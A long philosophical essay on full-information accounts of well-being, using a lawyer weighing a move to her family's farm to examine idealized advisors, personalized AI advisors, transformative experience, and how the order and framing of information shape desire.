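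Hedonism can conflict with two-tier internalism over an ascetic who is calm, well informed and indifferent to her own pleasure, and who would not care what any idealized version of herself wanted on the subject. Hedonism implies that pleasure is good for her, and two-tier internalism implies that it is not. A full-information account conflicts with two-tier internalism in the same way over Joan.

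If Sarch is right, Rosati's argument loses its first premise. But one of the main reasons full-information theorists looked to a person's desires, rather than to a list of things that are good for everyone, was that her good should engage her. A theorist who gives up that requirement to answer Rosati will need some other reason to consult the informed self.

Hawkins calls Sarch's criticisms important but keeps a narrower internalism that applies only to goods a person already has. If Samia is aware that she is a writer, writing is good for her in itself only if she responds positively to it or has a continuing positive engagement with it. If a person is unaware of something she has, it is good for her in itself only if she would have responded positively had she been aware of it. Hawkins puts no such condition on goods a person could have in the future. On this view, a person's best choice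 now is whichever one leads towards the best continuation of her life. If that continuation comes after a great change, she may not recognise the choice as good at all.

This handles both Samia and Joan well. Writing is not good for Samia, because she is a writer now and it does nothing for her. Learning empathy could be the best choice for Joan, even though the idea has no appeal for her today, as long as she would value the friendships once she had them. That condition is weak, since the contented pig would also meet it. Hawkins presents it only as a necessary condition, so she doesn't have to approve of the pig's life, but something else must then explain what is wrong with it. She doesn't expect to persuade everyone, and says that intuitions about internalism seem to fall on two sides of an unbridgeable divide.

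Hawkins's position seems the most reasonable of these, but it requires Joan to take her informed self's advice on trust. The informed Joan may be right about what Joan should choose, but Joan has nothing in herself to check the advice against.

### An advisor who was never Dana

An advisor who started out as oneself is easier to trust. Dana-Plus has Dana's childhood and her dread of life without a salary, along with all the extra knowledge. An AI assistant has some of that knowledge but lacks her history. According to Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, the advice of ordinary language models typically emerges from massive amounts of training data and human feedback on their answers, and it varies a good deal with the wording of the question.

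Some developers have built chatbots with a steadier character. DigiDan imitates the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and Father Justin gives Catholic advice about faith. Lang calls an advisor generic if it works from a fixed set of values or a creed. A utilitarian one might tell Dana to stay at her firm and give a third of her salary to charity. If Dana doesn't care about the argument, she is in Joan's position, and this advisor is not even a better-informed version of her. Lang also doubts that anyone would have reason to pick such an advisor without already half agreeing with it. Because it cannot revise its commitments, it will keep defending them however much Dana changes.

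Sobel's visitors ask local people about restaurants because the locals know the restaurants and because the visitors expect the locals to be like them in the relevant ways. An AI assistant may know a great deal about farm finance and the legal job market, and personalization is an attempt to make it like the user in the relevant ways too.

Lang imagines a personalized advisor that gathers information about its user from questionnaires, interviews, and perhaps her online activity. From this it builds a "digital duplicate" of her as she is now and a second model of her aspirational self, the person she wishes to be. It then gives the answer it predicts is most likely to narrow the gap between them. Lang says that such an advisor would tell her what she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wants to become, and never what is good without qualification.

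This is close to an ideal advisor account, with the aspirational self in place of the informed self. The change restores much of the connection Rosati wanted, because Dana already cares about her aspirations and is unlikely to find advice based on them alien.

But Dana's aspirations may rest on the same ignorance as her other wants. If the person she wishes to be is a farmer remembered from childhood summers, an assistant that models that person faithfully will steer her towards the farm without correcting her picture of it. Lang concedes that an aspirational self may be incomplete, romanticized or contradictory. The assistant can add facts about February and the debts. If those facts change what she aspires to, the model of her aspirations moves closer to Dana-Plus, but perhaps further from the person Dana said she wanted to be.

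### The Anchoring Problem

Aspirations also change over time, and a personalized advisor needs some way to respond. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. The advisor can "drop anchor" and preserve the values its user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adjust to the values or aspirations she holds now.

In Lang's example, a user staying with a generous host asks an AI advisor whether to eat the meat dish she has been offered. The advisor's models describe her as a lapsed vegetarian who aspires to be a strict one, so it reminds her of that aspiration. She replies that she does not identify with the person it describes. The models may have been wrong about her from the start, or right until her values changed. Or they may still be right, and she is denying it out of weakness of will or because she doesn't know herself well.

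If the person is honest and understands herself, what she says will help. Saying that she *never* held the value suggests that the advisor's model of her was wrong, while saying that she *no longer* holds it suggests that she has changed. But someone making excuses for a lapse will say the same things. An advisor that keeps to her earlier values may mistake a real change of heart for a lapse, and one that keeps updating to match her latest values may make the opposite mistake.

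Lang borrows a harder case from the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu. A man asks for utilitarian advice, finds it far too demanding and decides that he is not a utilitarian after all. He may have discovered what he really believes, or he may have found a respectable excuse for not following the advice.

Lang uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's work on people whose values conflict to tell such cases apart. The advisor should normally support the outlook that the user endorses when she deliberates, rather than the one that merely tempts her. Lang allows exceptions, citing Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that it is wrong. An advisor that followed Huck's considered values would have told him to turn Jim in. As a remedy, Lang proposes that the advisor and user reason through each apparent change together.

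Suppose Dana tells the assistant in January that she wants above all to work on the land. In March, after hints of a partnership at her firm, she says that she no longer does. An advisor anchored to her January values keeps recommending the farm, and one that follows her latest values switches to the law. Rosati's appeal to ordinary optimal conditions supports giving more weight to what Dana says when she is calm and has the available facts, but she may have been calm both times. A full-information theorist would ask what she learned in between, which both advisors ignore. Her March view is probably closer to the informed one if she spent February going through the farm's accounts, but it may not be if she spent the month having lunch with the senior partner.

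A further difficulty is what Lang calls the interference problem. People tend to trust machines more than they should, even about their own values. A user may therefore accept a false description of herself, which may then become true because she believes it. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells Dana that she has always cared more about land than about status. If she believes it and spends a year acting on it, she may come to care more about land, and anyone who then compares the assistant's advice with her values will find that they match.

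## Can one person take in all the lives to be compared?

Joan can take her informed self's advice on trust only if that self could exist. David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that such a self may be impossible, because no single mind could take in everything that a comparison of whole lives requires. Rosati reached a similar conclusion the following year. In *From Valuing to Value*, a review of Sobel's book defending subjectivism, Bramble still considers the 1994 argument the most serious objection to that view raised in thirty years.

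### Living every life in turn

Sobel starts from the claim that a person can judge some lives only by living them. Dana can read that lambing means three weeks of broken sleep, and this may tell her very little about what it is like to be the person who gets up for it every year. If Dana-Plus is to compare that life with a partnership at the firm, it seems that she needs to have lived both, along with any other life that Dana might lead. What happens next depends on how she goes about it:

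- If Dana-Plus can judge every life from facts about it, she does not have to live any of them, and the argument stops here.
- If she has to live them, she may remember the earlier lives while she lives the later ones. This is the serial model. Her memories then colour the later lives, so she does not find out what those lives would be like for Dana.
- She may instead forget each life before she starts the next, and get all her memories back at the end. This is the amnesia model. She then has to judge the lives from memory, and remembering a life may be very different from living it.

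The serial model goes wrong with experiences that a person can have only once, such as a first kiss. If Dana-Plus remembers her first kiss from one life, the first kiss of her next life won't be a first for her. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, makes the same point about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, since someone who lived through 1963 repeatedly would feel the shock of the news only once. The problem extends beyond firsts and surprises. Fear of failure and death is part of what Dana's life is like, but someone who knows that she has many more lives to come will hardly feel that fear as Dana does.

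The amnesia model avoids this, since Dana-Plus lives each life believing that it is the only one. But crazy88 and the co-author explain that when her memories return, her outlook has been formed by all her lives, and it may be so unlike the outlook she had in any one of them that she cannot judge that life properly. Suppose that in one life Dana becomes a partner and takes great pleasure in wearing down opponents who can't afford a long case. In another, she runs a small business and loses everything in just such a case. When Dana-Plus recalls the partner's pleasure, she will probably wince. Since the partner felt no such discomfort, Dana-Plus is not recalling that life as it was. But she winces because of something she has learned, so a theorist who wants her to be fully informed can't simply remove the reaction.

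Sobel also suggested that the process might drive Dana-Plus mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone who could stay sane would be too different from Dana to speak for her. This objection seems weaker than the one about recall. A theorist who has already given Dana-Plus an enormous memory can presumably make her emotionally resilient too, and Dana would be unlikely to reject an advisor for being calm.

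### An advisor without a character

Rosati's second argument concerns the person making the choice. Norlin contrasts choosing between lives with choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream does not change a person's tastes, so she judges both flavours with the same palate. But someone choosing between a life of close sympathy for other people and a life of what Norlin calls "resolute obtuseness" is choosing which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. Rosati thought that an advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer one to the other.

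Joan's informed self had to acquire empathy to understand Joan's friends. On this argument, she must also appreciate Joan's bluntness as Joan does, including the ease of speaking her mind without thinking about how others take it. A person can't feel that ease while also feeling the friends' discomfort.

Norlin objects that Rosati never demonstrates that such an advisor is impossible and can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. This objection is fair. People who have lost a religious faith can sometimes describe very well what it was like to have it, and they still have preferences. But they usually judge the faith from their current perspective, as Rosati would expect.

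Shemmer condenses what Sobel and Rosati share into a simpler argument. To decide which way of experiencing an event is best, the informed self would have to occupy conflicting points of view at once, and nobody can do that. Shemmer thinks this argument succeeds against Railton's view as Railton stated it. But comparing experiences doesn't seem to require occupying conflicting points of view at once. Campbell concedes that nobody could fully appreciate, at one moment, both a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it. But we easily compare the tastes of chocolate and strawberry, even though nobody can fully appreciate both at one moment either.

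This answers the demand for simultaneity. It doesn't answer the worry about the chameleon, because the person comparing chocolate with strawberry has the same palate throughout. Campbell replies that the informed self does have a perspective, since all those lives are now her experiences, just as Dana's days are Dana's. That gives her a history, but it doesn't yet show that the history would leave her with any particular preferences, or that those preferences would have much to do with Dana.

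### Which Dana should we inform?

A theorist might therefore insist that Dana-Plus keep Dana's character and judge all the lives from that standpoint. But Dana's character changes, and Dana today and Dana in thirty years may care about different things even when neither is missing any facts. Their informed selves may then give conflicting advice, which Sobel called the problem of too many voices.

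crazy88 and the co-author consider the obvious ways out. Picking the informed self of one particular moment looks arbitrary. Combining them all requires some rate of exchange between what matters to Dana at thirty-five and what matters to her at sixty-five, and it is unclear where that would come from. We could also say that full information would bring them into agreement, but this is a substantial claim that needs its own defence. The two writers would rather have simulated versions of the person vote, though they admit that none of these versions could compare her own life with all the others.

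The disagreement can also depend on the choice itself. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a person who will become a perfectionist about marriage if she marries, and will then think her own marriage falls short. If she stays single, her standards will be lower and she will wish she had married. Whichever life she chooses, she will prefer the other, while in a companion case she will prefer the one she has chosen. Waiting to see how things turn out would not help, because her later preferences would count against either choice in the first case and for either choice in the second.

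Dana may well be in the second position. After twenty years, she would be glad of her choice whether she had left the law to farm or stayed and become a partner. Sobel's later work, as Bramble reports it, favours a time-neutral subjectivism that takes account of a person's informed concerns at every stage of her life. He suggests counting a desire only if it is about the time at which she has it, so that a childhood wish to drive a fire engine gives a forty-year-old no reason to drive one. This handles the childhood wish sensibly, but it doesn't settle Dana's choice. She would be satisfied at fifty in either life, and she still has to compare the two.

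### Does she have to live the lives at all?

The serial and amnesia models are needed only if there are lives that a person cannot judge without living them. In his 2006 doctoral thesis, *Development and Defense of a Desire-satisfaction Conception of Well-being*, Anton Tupa denied that there are such lives. He argued that an advisor could assess a life without error from propositional knowledge (knowledge that something is the case) and need never adopt the point of view of the person living it. He doubted that knowing what an experience is like is a way of evaluating it.

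The case of Sobel, who has never tasted pineapple, helps to show what is right about this. Suppose a friend who knows his taste in food tells him he would love it. If he trusts the friend, he knows enough to order some, and tasting it will only confirm what he has heard. In the same way, Dana-Plus might know that Dana would enjoy the farm from her third winter onwards, and how much.

But the friend's remark is useful because there is already a fact about how pineapple would suit Sobel's palate. The corresponding fact about Dana would be which life she would prefer if she properly understood both, and Sobel and Rosati doubt that there is always such a fact. A hedonist can avoid this problem, because each life contains a certain amount of pleasure whether or not anyone compares them. Tupa's reply therefore fits the tracking reading well.

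On the grounding reading, what Dana-Plus knows has to shape what she wants, and Sidgwick's champagne drinker, unmoved by the headache he foresees, is a warning here. If Dana-Plus knows everything about February on the farm in that flat way, her wants may be no better than his. If we require the knowledge to be vivid enough to move her, it starts to look a lot like experience. (Perhaps vivid imagination falls somewhere between the two, as Sidgwick and Railton presumably hoped.)

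### Comparing lives two at a time

Campbell keeps the requirement of experience and tries to make the amnesia model work. His idealized person can enter any of her possible lives and live it with no memory of another. She then wakes as if from a vivid dream and recalls exactly how each moment felt at the time, whatever she thinks of it now. She can go back as often as she likes. The philosopher Don Loeb had worried that repetition would make her bored or bitter, but she forgets everything each time she enters, so each visit is like the first.

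She compares the lives in pairs and scores them. A life gets two points for each win and none for a loss, and both lives get one point if she can't confidently tell which was better. She needs the points because two lives can each be too close to call against a third even when she is sure which of the two is better. Suppose she can't decide between lives X and Y, or between Y and Z, but is sure that X is better than Z. X scores 1 + 2 = 3, Y scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Z scores 0 + 1 = 1, so Y ranks in the middle although she couldn't rank it against either X or Z directly.

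This goes a long way towards answering Sobel, but Campbell asks a different question: which life *felt* better to the person living it. He treats this as only one part of her well-being. If how good a life feels is a fact about the experience, anyone who has the experience should give the same answer, so it no longer matters which Dana we idealize or whether she has a settled character. Campbell remarks that even a laboratory rat might make the comparison by pressing levers.

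A full-information theorist needs to know what Dana-Plus *wants*, and Campbell is clear that this can differ from what would be most satisfying. The most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and he hopes that most of us, fully informed, would not want it for ourselves. But if the question is again what Dana-Plus wants, the disagreement among informed selves returns.

The scoring also becomes less reliable when it records preferences. Suppose that Dana-Plus can't choose between the farm and the law, so each gets a point. We then add a third life, on the same farm but with a roof that always leaks. She prefers the dry farm to the leaking one, which earns the dry farm two points, but she still can't choose between the leaking farm and the law. The dry farm now has three points, the law two and the leaking farm one. If we had instead added a legal career with a worse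 office, the law would have won. The winner depends on which inferior life we include, even though neither the farm nor the law has changed.

Campbell can reply that this won't happen with felt satisfaction, because he assumes that all experiences lie on a single scale. On such a scale, Dana-Plus should not find both patterns, at least if differences of the same size are equally easy to notice. Campbell defends the assumption by comparing a good Thai meal with an hour of playing catch with one's son. If the two seem impossible to compare, we can spoil the meal a little at a time, with a hair in the food and then a huffy waiter, until the game is obviously better. This shows that a large enough difference settles the matter, but not that there was an exact answer before the meal was spoiled.

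Sobel has since become more hopeful. In a postscript that Bramble describes, he suggests that a series of pairwise comparisons might be enough, without comparing every life with every other. He also considers scoring each life separately by how far it satisfies the preferences the person has within it, so that one life might be "74 percent satisfied". Bramble doubts that either idea will work. He asks how a person's preferences about her own life could be well enough informed to have authority if she knows little about the other lives she might have led. One might add that a man who had settled into a dull but contented life could score close to 100 percent.

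### Lives that nobody can rank

We could also accept that a person's good is sometimes indeterminate. An account of Dana's good may not have to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness does not have to classify every head as bald or not bald. If some ways of fully informing her would lead her to want the farm and others the law, perhaps neither life is better for her. This differs from a tie, because if the two lives were exactly equal, mending the farm's roof would make the farm better. In the case above, mending the roof makes no difference to whether Dana-Plus can choose.

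This reply considerably limits the damage to the theory. Dana-Plus would surely prefer either life to forty years in prison, whatever order she lived them in, and Sobel's argument doesn't suggest otherwise. But the theory would probably help least with the choices people most want help with. Dana would get some comfort from learning that neither choice is a mistake, though she may have hoped for more help.

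Such gaps matter less on the tracking reading. Fumagalli, in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, quotes the claim that the preferences of people who are good judges of their own good will be "reliable indicators" of it. An indicator can be reliable without settling every case. On the grounding reading, if Dana-Plus has no preference between two lives, there is no further fact about which is better for Dana.

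### Transformative experience

Actual people face a version of the same problem. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes her central preferences. A transformative experience does both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love, which can change a person's plans and whom she wants to spend time with. According to *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021), moving to a new city or starting a new job can also be transformative. The farm would involve both kinds of change for Dana.

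In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul applies the idea to having children. Many people decide whether to have a child by imagining what being a parent would be like for them. Paul argues that deciding this way is not rational, whether they choose to have a child or not. If she is right, Dana should not choose by picturing herself on the farm, however carefully she does it.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* that a person can estimate the value of an experience she has never had. This seems right in many cases. Someone who has never broken a leg doesn't know what it is like, but she has excellent reason to think it is bad. Dana could likewise form a fair estimate of the farm from people who resemble her and have tried it.

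The estimate is harder to make when the experience also changes what a person wants. *Transformative Experience* (Paul 2014) describes someone with a single chance to become a vampire, of a humane kind that drinks only the blood of well-treated farm animals. All her friends and family have already become vampires, and they tell her it is the best thing that ever happened to them. They may be sincere, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires. Similarly, many parents come to prefer having had the particular child they had, which they could not have preferred beforehand. Their gladness is good evidence that a new parent will also be glad, but much weaker evidence that she would have been worse off without the child.

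If Dana-Plus has had all the experiences, which were supposed to free her of Paul's problem, she has also been through every change of preference that comes with them. Sobel's and Rosati's objections arise from those changes.

### What an AI could add for Dana

Suppose Dana asks her assistant what life on the farm would be like. The assistant could gather accounts from lawyers who took up farming, including some who went back to law. It could describe a February morning in as much detail as she has patience for, and take her through ten imagined years, with a bad harvest in the fourth and an offer for the land in the seventh.

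If Tupa is right, this could in principle be enough, provided the material is accurate and complete. If Sobel is right that people can judge some lives only by living them, no amount of description will be enough for those lives. *Mother Knows Best* argues that there are significant barriers to conveying what pregnancy is like to people who have never been pregnant. The barriers are probably lower for farming, since Dana has been cold and tired before and knows the house. She needs no special experience to understand the debts, the working hours and her chances of returning to the law. Description helps least with what it would be like to *be* someone who has farmed for ten years, whose friends are farmers and who no longer wonders what her old firm is doing.

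A simulation Dana could enter might come closer. But the more it resembles living on the farm, the more it raises the difficulties of the serial and amnesia models. If Dana remembers that she is a lawyer who can stop whenever she likes, a simulated bad harvest won't frighten her as a real one would. If the simulation somehow made her forget this, she would still have to judge the farm afterwards from memory, with an outlook the simulation helped form.

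As with the vampires, the choice may have shaped the preferences of the people who testify about it. Forty former lawyers may tell Dana that leaving was the best thing they ever did, and forty partners may say the same about staying. An assistant could make this testimony more useful by looking for people who resembled Dana before they chose, and for records of what they expected at the time. Dana would then learn something about how farming changes people as well as whether they end up pleased. She would still have to decide how much weight to give now to the preferences of the person she might become.

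She might be tempted to leave that to the assistant as well, since it seems like the ideal judge of both lives when it can write convincingly as a contented farmer and, a minute later, as a contented partner. But this ability is close to what worried Rosati about the chameleon. Being able to speak for either life does not give the assistant a reason to prefer one on Dana's behalf. If it recommends the farm, Dana needs to know whether the recommendation rests on her own concerns, the testimony it happened to collect, or some tendency left by its training.

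## Does the order of the information change what a person ends up wanting?

Suppose Dana-Plus can take in all the information and still be recognisably Dana. She would have to learn the facts in some form and order, since nobody can dwell on the farm's debts, the winter mornings and the satisfactions of a good contract all at once. If a different form or order would have left her with different desires, then there are several fully informed Danas who want different things. A full-information account needs a way to determine which of them sets the standard for what is good for Dana.

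### One fact, several ways of putting it

Brandt requires a person to represent the facts with ideal vividness. David Velleman objected in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that a person can represent the same fact in many ways, with different effects on what she wants.

Suppose Dana's parents have a loan equal to a third of what the farm is worth, and no other debts. An accountant could tell her this, or that the family owns two thirds of the farm outright. Each statement follows from the other, and Brandt's ban on evaluative language excludes neither. Yet the first may make the farm seem like a burden and the second like an inheritance. Asking for more vividness doesn't help to choose between them, because Dana can picture the bank's third as vividly as the family's two thirds. The accountant could tell her both, but he would still have to choose which to say first.

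The same difficulty affects Brandt's test of relevance, which counts only the facts that affect a desire. The farm's average February temperature may not change what Dana wants, while a photograph of her father breaking the ice on a trough at six in the morning changes it a good deal. The cold then counts as relevant only when she learns of it through the photograph. Brandt therefore can't decide which facts are relevant before deciding how to present them.

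Vividness can also mislead. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard imagined someone dwelling vividly on the facts of digestion at dinner. The facts are true and relevant to what the diner is about to do, but they spoil his meal. Hardly anyone would conclude that the dinner was never good for him, or that he had enjoyed meals all his life only because he didn't know how digestion works.

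Brandt could reply that the disgust would wear off with repetition, as it presumably does for surgeons. That may be true of most people, but a diner whose disgust never wore off would then have an irrational desire for dinner. A better reply is that this diner has his facts out of proportion, because he pictures his stomach in great detail and ignores the food and the conversation. This seems right, but it relies on a judgement about how much attention each fact deserves, and Brandt wanted to do without such judgements.

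Don Loeb developed the objection in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995). On a causal account, an informed desire is whichever desire the information would cause. But the diner who loses his appetite and the diner who keeps it may have the same information, and it has had its effect on both. Loeb claimed that a causal account gives us no way to determine which manner of presentation is right. To call the first diner's reaction distorted, we have to say how a person *ought* to respond to facts about digestion, and we can't learn that from causal facts.

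A causal theorist might try to pick out a way of presenting information without judging whether it is a good one. The theorist could choose the way people usually learn things, but people usually learn about new cars from advertisements, which are designed to sell them. The theorist could instead choose the presentation that affects desire most, but then a description that puts someone off dinner would count against eating it. Letting Dana decide which presentations she trusts is more attractive, since it relies on her own attitudes. But her choice wouldn't carry much weight unless she knew about the presentations, and it might depend on how somebody described them to her. That is harmless if she makes the same choice however they are described, but there is no guarantee that she will.

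The tracking reading makes it easier to explain why one presentation is better than another. A hedonist can say that the best presentation is the one that brings a person's desires into line with what she would enjoy. On this view, the thoughts about digestion mislead the diner because he would have enjoyed the meal without them. On the grounding reading, there is no good beyond his informed desires against which to judge a presentation.

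### Why beliefs need not depend on order

Hu, Pessiglione and colleagues (2019) explain in *Order matters* that standard theories of decision assume stable utility functions, which measure how much a person wants each outcome. Her choices should therefore not depend on how she acquired her information, including the order in which she learned it. There is a simple argument that her beliefs, at least, need not depend on that order.

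Suppose Dana is wondering whether the farm would make a profit in a normal year, and her odds that it would are even, or 1. She then learns two facts. A neighbour with similar land made a profit last year, which is three times as likely if the family's farm is profitable as if it isn't. Her parents have also put off mending the barn, which is half as likely if the farm is profitable as if it isn't. The likelihood ratios of the two facts are therefore 3 and 1/2. Suppose also that the facts are independent, meaning that once we know whether the farm is profitable, neither makes the other more or less likely.

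The usual rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, known as conditioning, tells Dana to multiply her odds by each likelihood ratio:

- If she hears about the neighbour first, her odds go from 1 to 3 and then to 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.
- If she hears about the barn first, her odds go from 1 to 1/2 and then to 1/2 × 3 = 1.5.

Odds of 1.5 are a probability of 60 per cent, which is where she ends the day in both cases. At lunch she is at 75 per cent in the first case and 33 per cent in the second, so she may feel quite differently about the farm then. If the facts were not independent, the ratio for the second fact would depend on the first, but the order would still make no difference to her final opinion, provided she used the right ratios.

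The order in which people learn facts can affect what they believe, but a full-information theorist can say that it doesn't affect what the informed self believes. If two informed selves start with the same opinions, learn the same facts in a different order and end up with different beliefs, at least one of them has made a mistake, and the idealization removes mistakes.

Some order dependence in *choices* disappears for the same reason. In *Order dependence in preference elicitation*, MacIver imagines being offered a choice between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a set of 1,000 logical formulas is satisfiable, meaning that some way of labelling their variables true or false makes every formula true. Finding such a labelling could take far more work than $100 is worth, so he takes the $100. But suppose he had first been offered a bet that pays $200 if one particular labelling works. Checking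 one labelling is just about worth the trouble, so he checks it, finds that it works and takes the $200. When he then gets the original offer, he takes the $200 again, because he already knows that the formulas are satisfiable.

MacIver would choose differently depending on which question came first, and his choices would be sensible either way. Railton's A+, who has unlimited powers of thought, would see at once whether the formulas were satisfiable and give the same answers in either order, so in this case the idealization works as its defenders hope.

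It does less for desires that don't depend on reasoning. No rule of logic determines how much Dana's wish for the farm should weaken when she pictures her father at the trough. If the picture affects her more on Tuesday, after a pleasant memory, than it would have on Monday, she hasn't necessarily made a mistake on either day.

### A desire that moves halfway

A small model shows how this could happen. It is an illustration, and not a psychological finding about how desires change. Let Dana's desire for the farm run from −1, the strongest aversion, to +1, the strongest desire, and let it start at 0. Every fact has a pull, which is the point on this scale that it draws her towards. Each time she dwells on a fact, her desire moves halfway from where it is to that point:

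new desire = (old desire + pull) / 2

She now learns two facts. The summer evenings on the farm are as lovely as she remembers, which has a pull of +1, and the debts are large, which has a pull of −1.

| Order | Start | After the first fact | After the second fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings, then debts | 0 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Debts, then evenings | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

With the same two facts, she ends up mildly against the farm in one order and mildly in favour of it in the other.

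Repeating the information, as Brandt requires, does not solve this. Suppose Dana goes through the evenings and then the debts, over and over. If her desire is *x* at the start of a round, it is (*x* − 1)/4 at the end. Starting from 0, she ends successive rounds at −0.25, about −0.31 and about −0.33, approaching −1/3. If each round ends with the evenings instead, her desire at the end of each round approaches +1/3. However long she continues, her desire keeps swinging between values near these two, and what she wants depends on which fact she thought about last.

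Each round of repetition leaves only a quarter of the desire she began that round with, so a passion for the farm left over from childhood would soon fade unless the facts supported it. This is much of what Brandt wanted from repetition, but it doesn't remove the influence of the latest fact. Smaller steps would reduce that influence without ending it. If each fact moved her only a tenth of the way, she would settle at about −0.05 or +0.05.

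The difference disappears if Dana becomes steadily harder to move, so that the first fact moves her desire all the way to its pull, the second moves it half of the way to its own pull, and the *n*th moves it 1/*n* of the way. Her desire is then always the average of the pulls so far, which doesn't depend on their order. After one round it is at 0 whichever fact came first, and with endless repetition it settles there.

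A theorist who says the informed self's desires should change in this way needs a reason for choosing this rule other than that it gives a stable answer. Loeb's point applies to rules for changing desires as much as to ways of presenting facts.

The rule also depends on each fact having the same pull wherever it comes in the sequence. Suppose Dana is a little defensive, so a fact has only half its usual pull when it goes against her current inclination. If she starts with the evenings, she goes to +1. The debts then draw her only towards −0.5, and she ends the round at +0.25. If she starts with the debts, she ends the round at −0.25. The shrinking steps no longer help, however often she repeats the facts, because she returns to the same value at the end of every round. The fact that came first therefore permanently determines which way she leans.

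### What order does to people

Shoppers look more like this defensive Dana than like the one who moves halfway. Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006), in *Leader-Driven Primacy*, changed which brand people favoured by changing the order of the information about the products. They managed this even in a study where one of the options was markedly superior. Once a brand has taken an early lead, people seem to interpret what they learn next in its favour. In a third study, the researchers asked people to concentrate on each brand as a whole instead of on its separate features, and early good news about a brand then influenced them less. Dana could perhaps do something similar by considering the farm as a whole life before going through its advantages one at a time. (A shopper choosing between unfamiliar brands has hardly any settled preference for the order to disturb, so one would expect a smaller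 effect on a choice of career.)

The order of evidence doesn't always matter. Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* (2022) describes experiments in which Engel and colleagues gave people 12 pieces of evidence, six facts and six background beliefs, about a company that accused an employee of stealing money from its safe. What came first did not drive the verdict, although lawyers often assume that whoever tells the first story wins because listeners then accept what fits the story and explain away the rest. People in these experiments were judging whether something had happened, not deciding what they wanted, but one invented case is not enough to establish that order affects desires and not beliefs.

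Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, also tested people whose job is to think carefully about such cases. They gave moral puzzles in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone can save them in the first puzzle by flipping a switch that sends the trolley towards one person, and in the second by pushing a person off a footbridge into its path. Other pairs compared a drunk driver who kills someone with one who gets home safely, or snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer him one's own.

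All three groups showed order effects of similar size. People who read about the footbridge first were more likely to judge the two trolley cases alike than people who read about the switch first. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. A philosopher's verdicts may therefore have partly shaped the principles she thought explained them. However, order affected philosophers' acceptance of only two of the three principles in the study and non-philosophers' acceptance of only the third, and the researchers called this evidence tentative.

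Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tried several ways to reduce the effect. Their second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. More than half of the philosophers were professors who specialised in ethics or counted it as an area of competence. The researchers told a random half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Everyone rated two trolley-style cases, in random order, on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. The cases were so well known that a philosopher who read one could probably guess what was coming next.

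The philosophers showed substantial order effects, no smaller than those of the other academics, and the enforced delay did not reduce them. The effects were also no smaller among people who already knew the puzzles, said their opinions had been stable beforehand, or claimed expertise on the issues in question.

The same study also tested wording, which is closer to Velleman's objection. Some participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people. They could choose a programme that would save 200 of them for certain, or one with a quarter chance of saving all 800 and a three-quarters chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes described by the number of deaths. In research on such cases, people tend to prefer the safe programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths. The philosophers were as susceptible to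 this effect as the other participants.

Later work gives a slightly more favourable picture of expertise. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports a large preregistered study of five framing effects in moral philosophers and laypeople. Overall, framing influenced both groups. It influenced philosophers somewhat less, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the effects were considered separately, only the type of framing used in the disease case clearly affected the philosophers. Laypeople also gave different answers depending on whether a question mentioned five swimmers being saved or a fisherman being killed, although one of the researchers conceded that this result would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests.

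Horvath and Wiegmann showed everyone the five scenarios in the same order, so they did not test order effects, but they write that other researchers have since confirmed these effects in philosophers. Their study also gives a reason for caution about this literature. It suggests that another reported bias, a tendency to judge an act differently depending on whether one is doing it or watching it, probably doesn't exist in either group.

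These experiments differ from Dana's decision. The philosophers were judging strangers in imaginary emergencies, and 15 seconds is much less reflection than Brandt had in mind. But someone who has taught the trolley problem for years has considered it repeatedly, from many angles, and the order of two paragraphs can apparently still affect her judgement. That counts against the hope that reflection alone will remove order dependence. In the 2012 study, though, the order affected judgements about the switch more than judgements about the footbridge. Some opinions are evidently firmer than others, so these results don't show that order could overturn every preference.

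Dana would face the same problem if she thought things through alone. Her memories and worries come to mind in some order, and a small change in the question she asks herself can change which of them comes first. "What would I lose by leaving?" and "What would I gain by going?" are likely to bring different thoughts to mind first.

### Averaging over the orders

Railton could try to avoid the issue by stipulating that A+ holds every fact vividly in mind at once, in no order. But nobody has formed a desire that way, so we have little idea what A+ would want. The facts would also still need to be represented in his mind in some form. Most theorists will have to accept that different orders can produce different informed desires and decide what to do about it.

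Defenders of full-information accounts could average the results across all the orders instead of choosing one. In the halfway model, Dana ends at −0.25 in one order and +0.25 in the other, which averages to 0. A dozen facts have 479,001,600 possible orders, but this is no objection in principle, since the informed self was always hypothetical.

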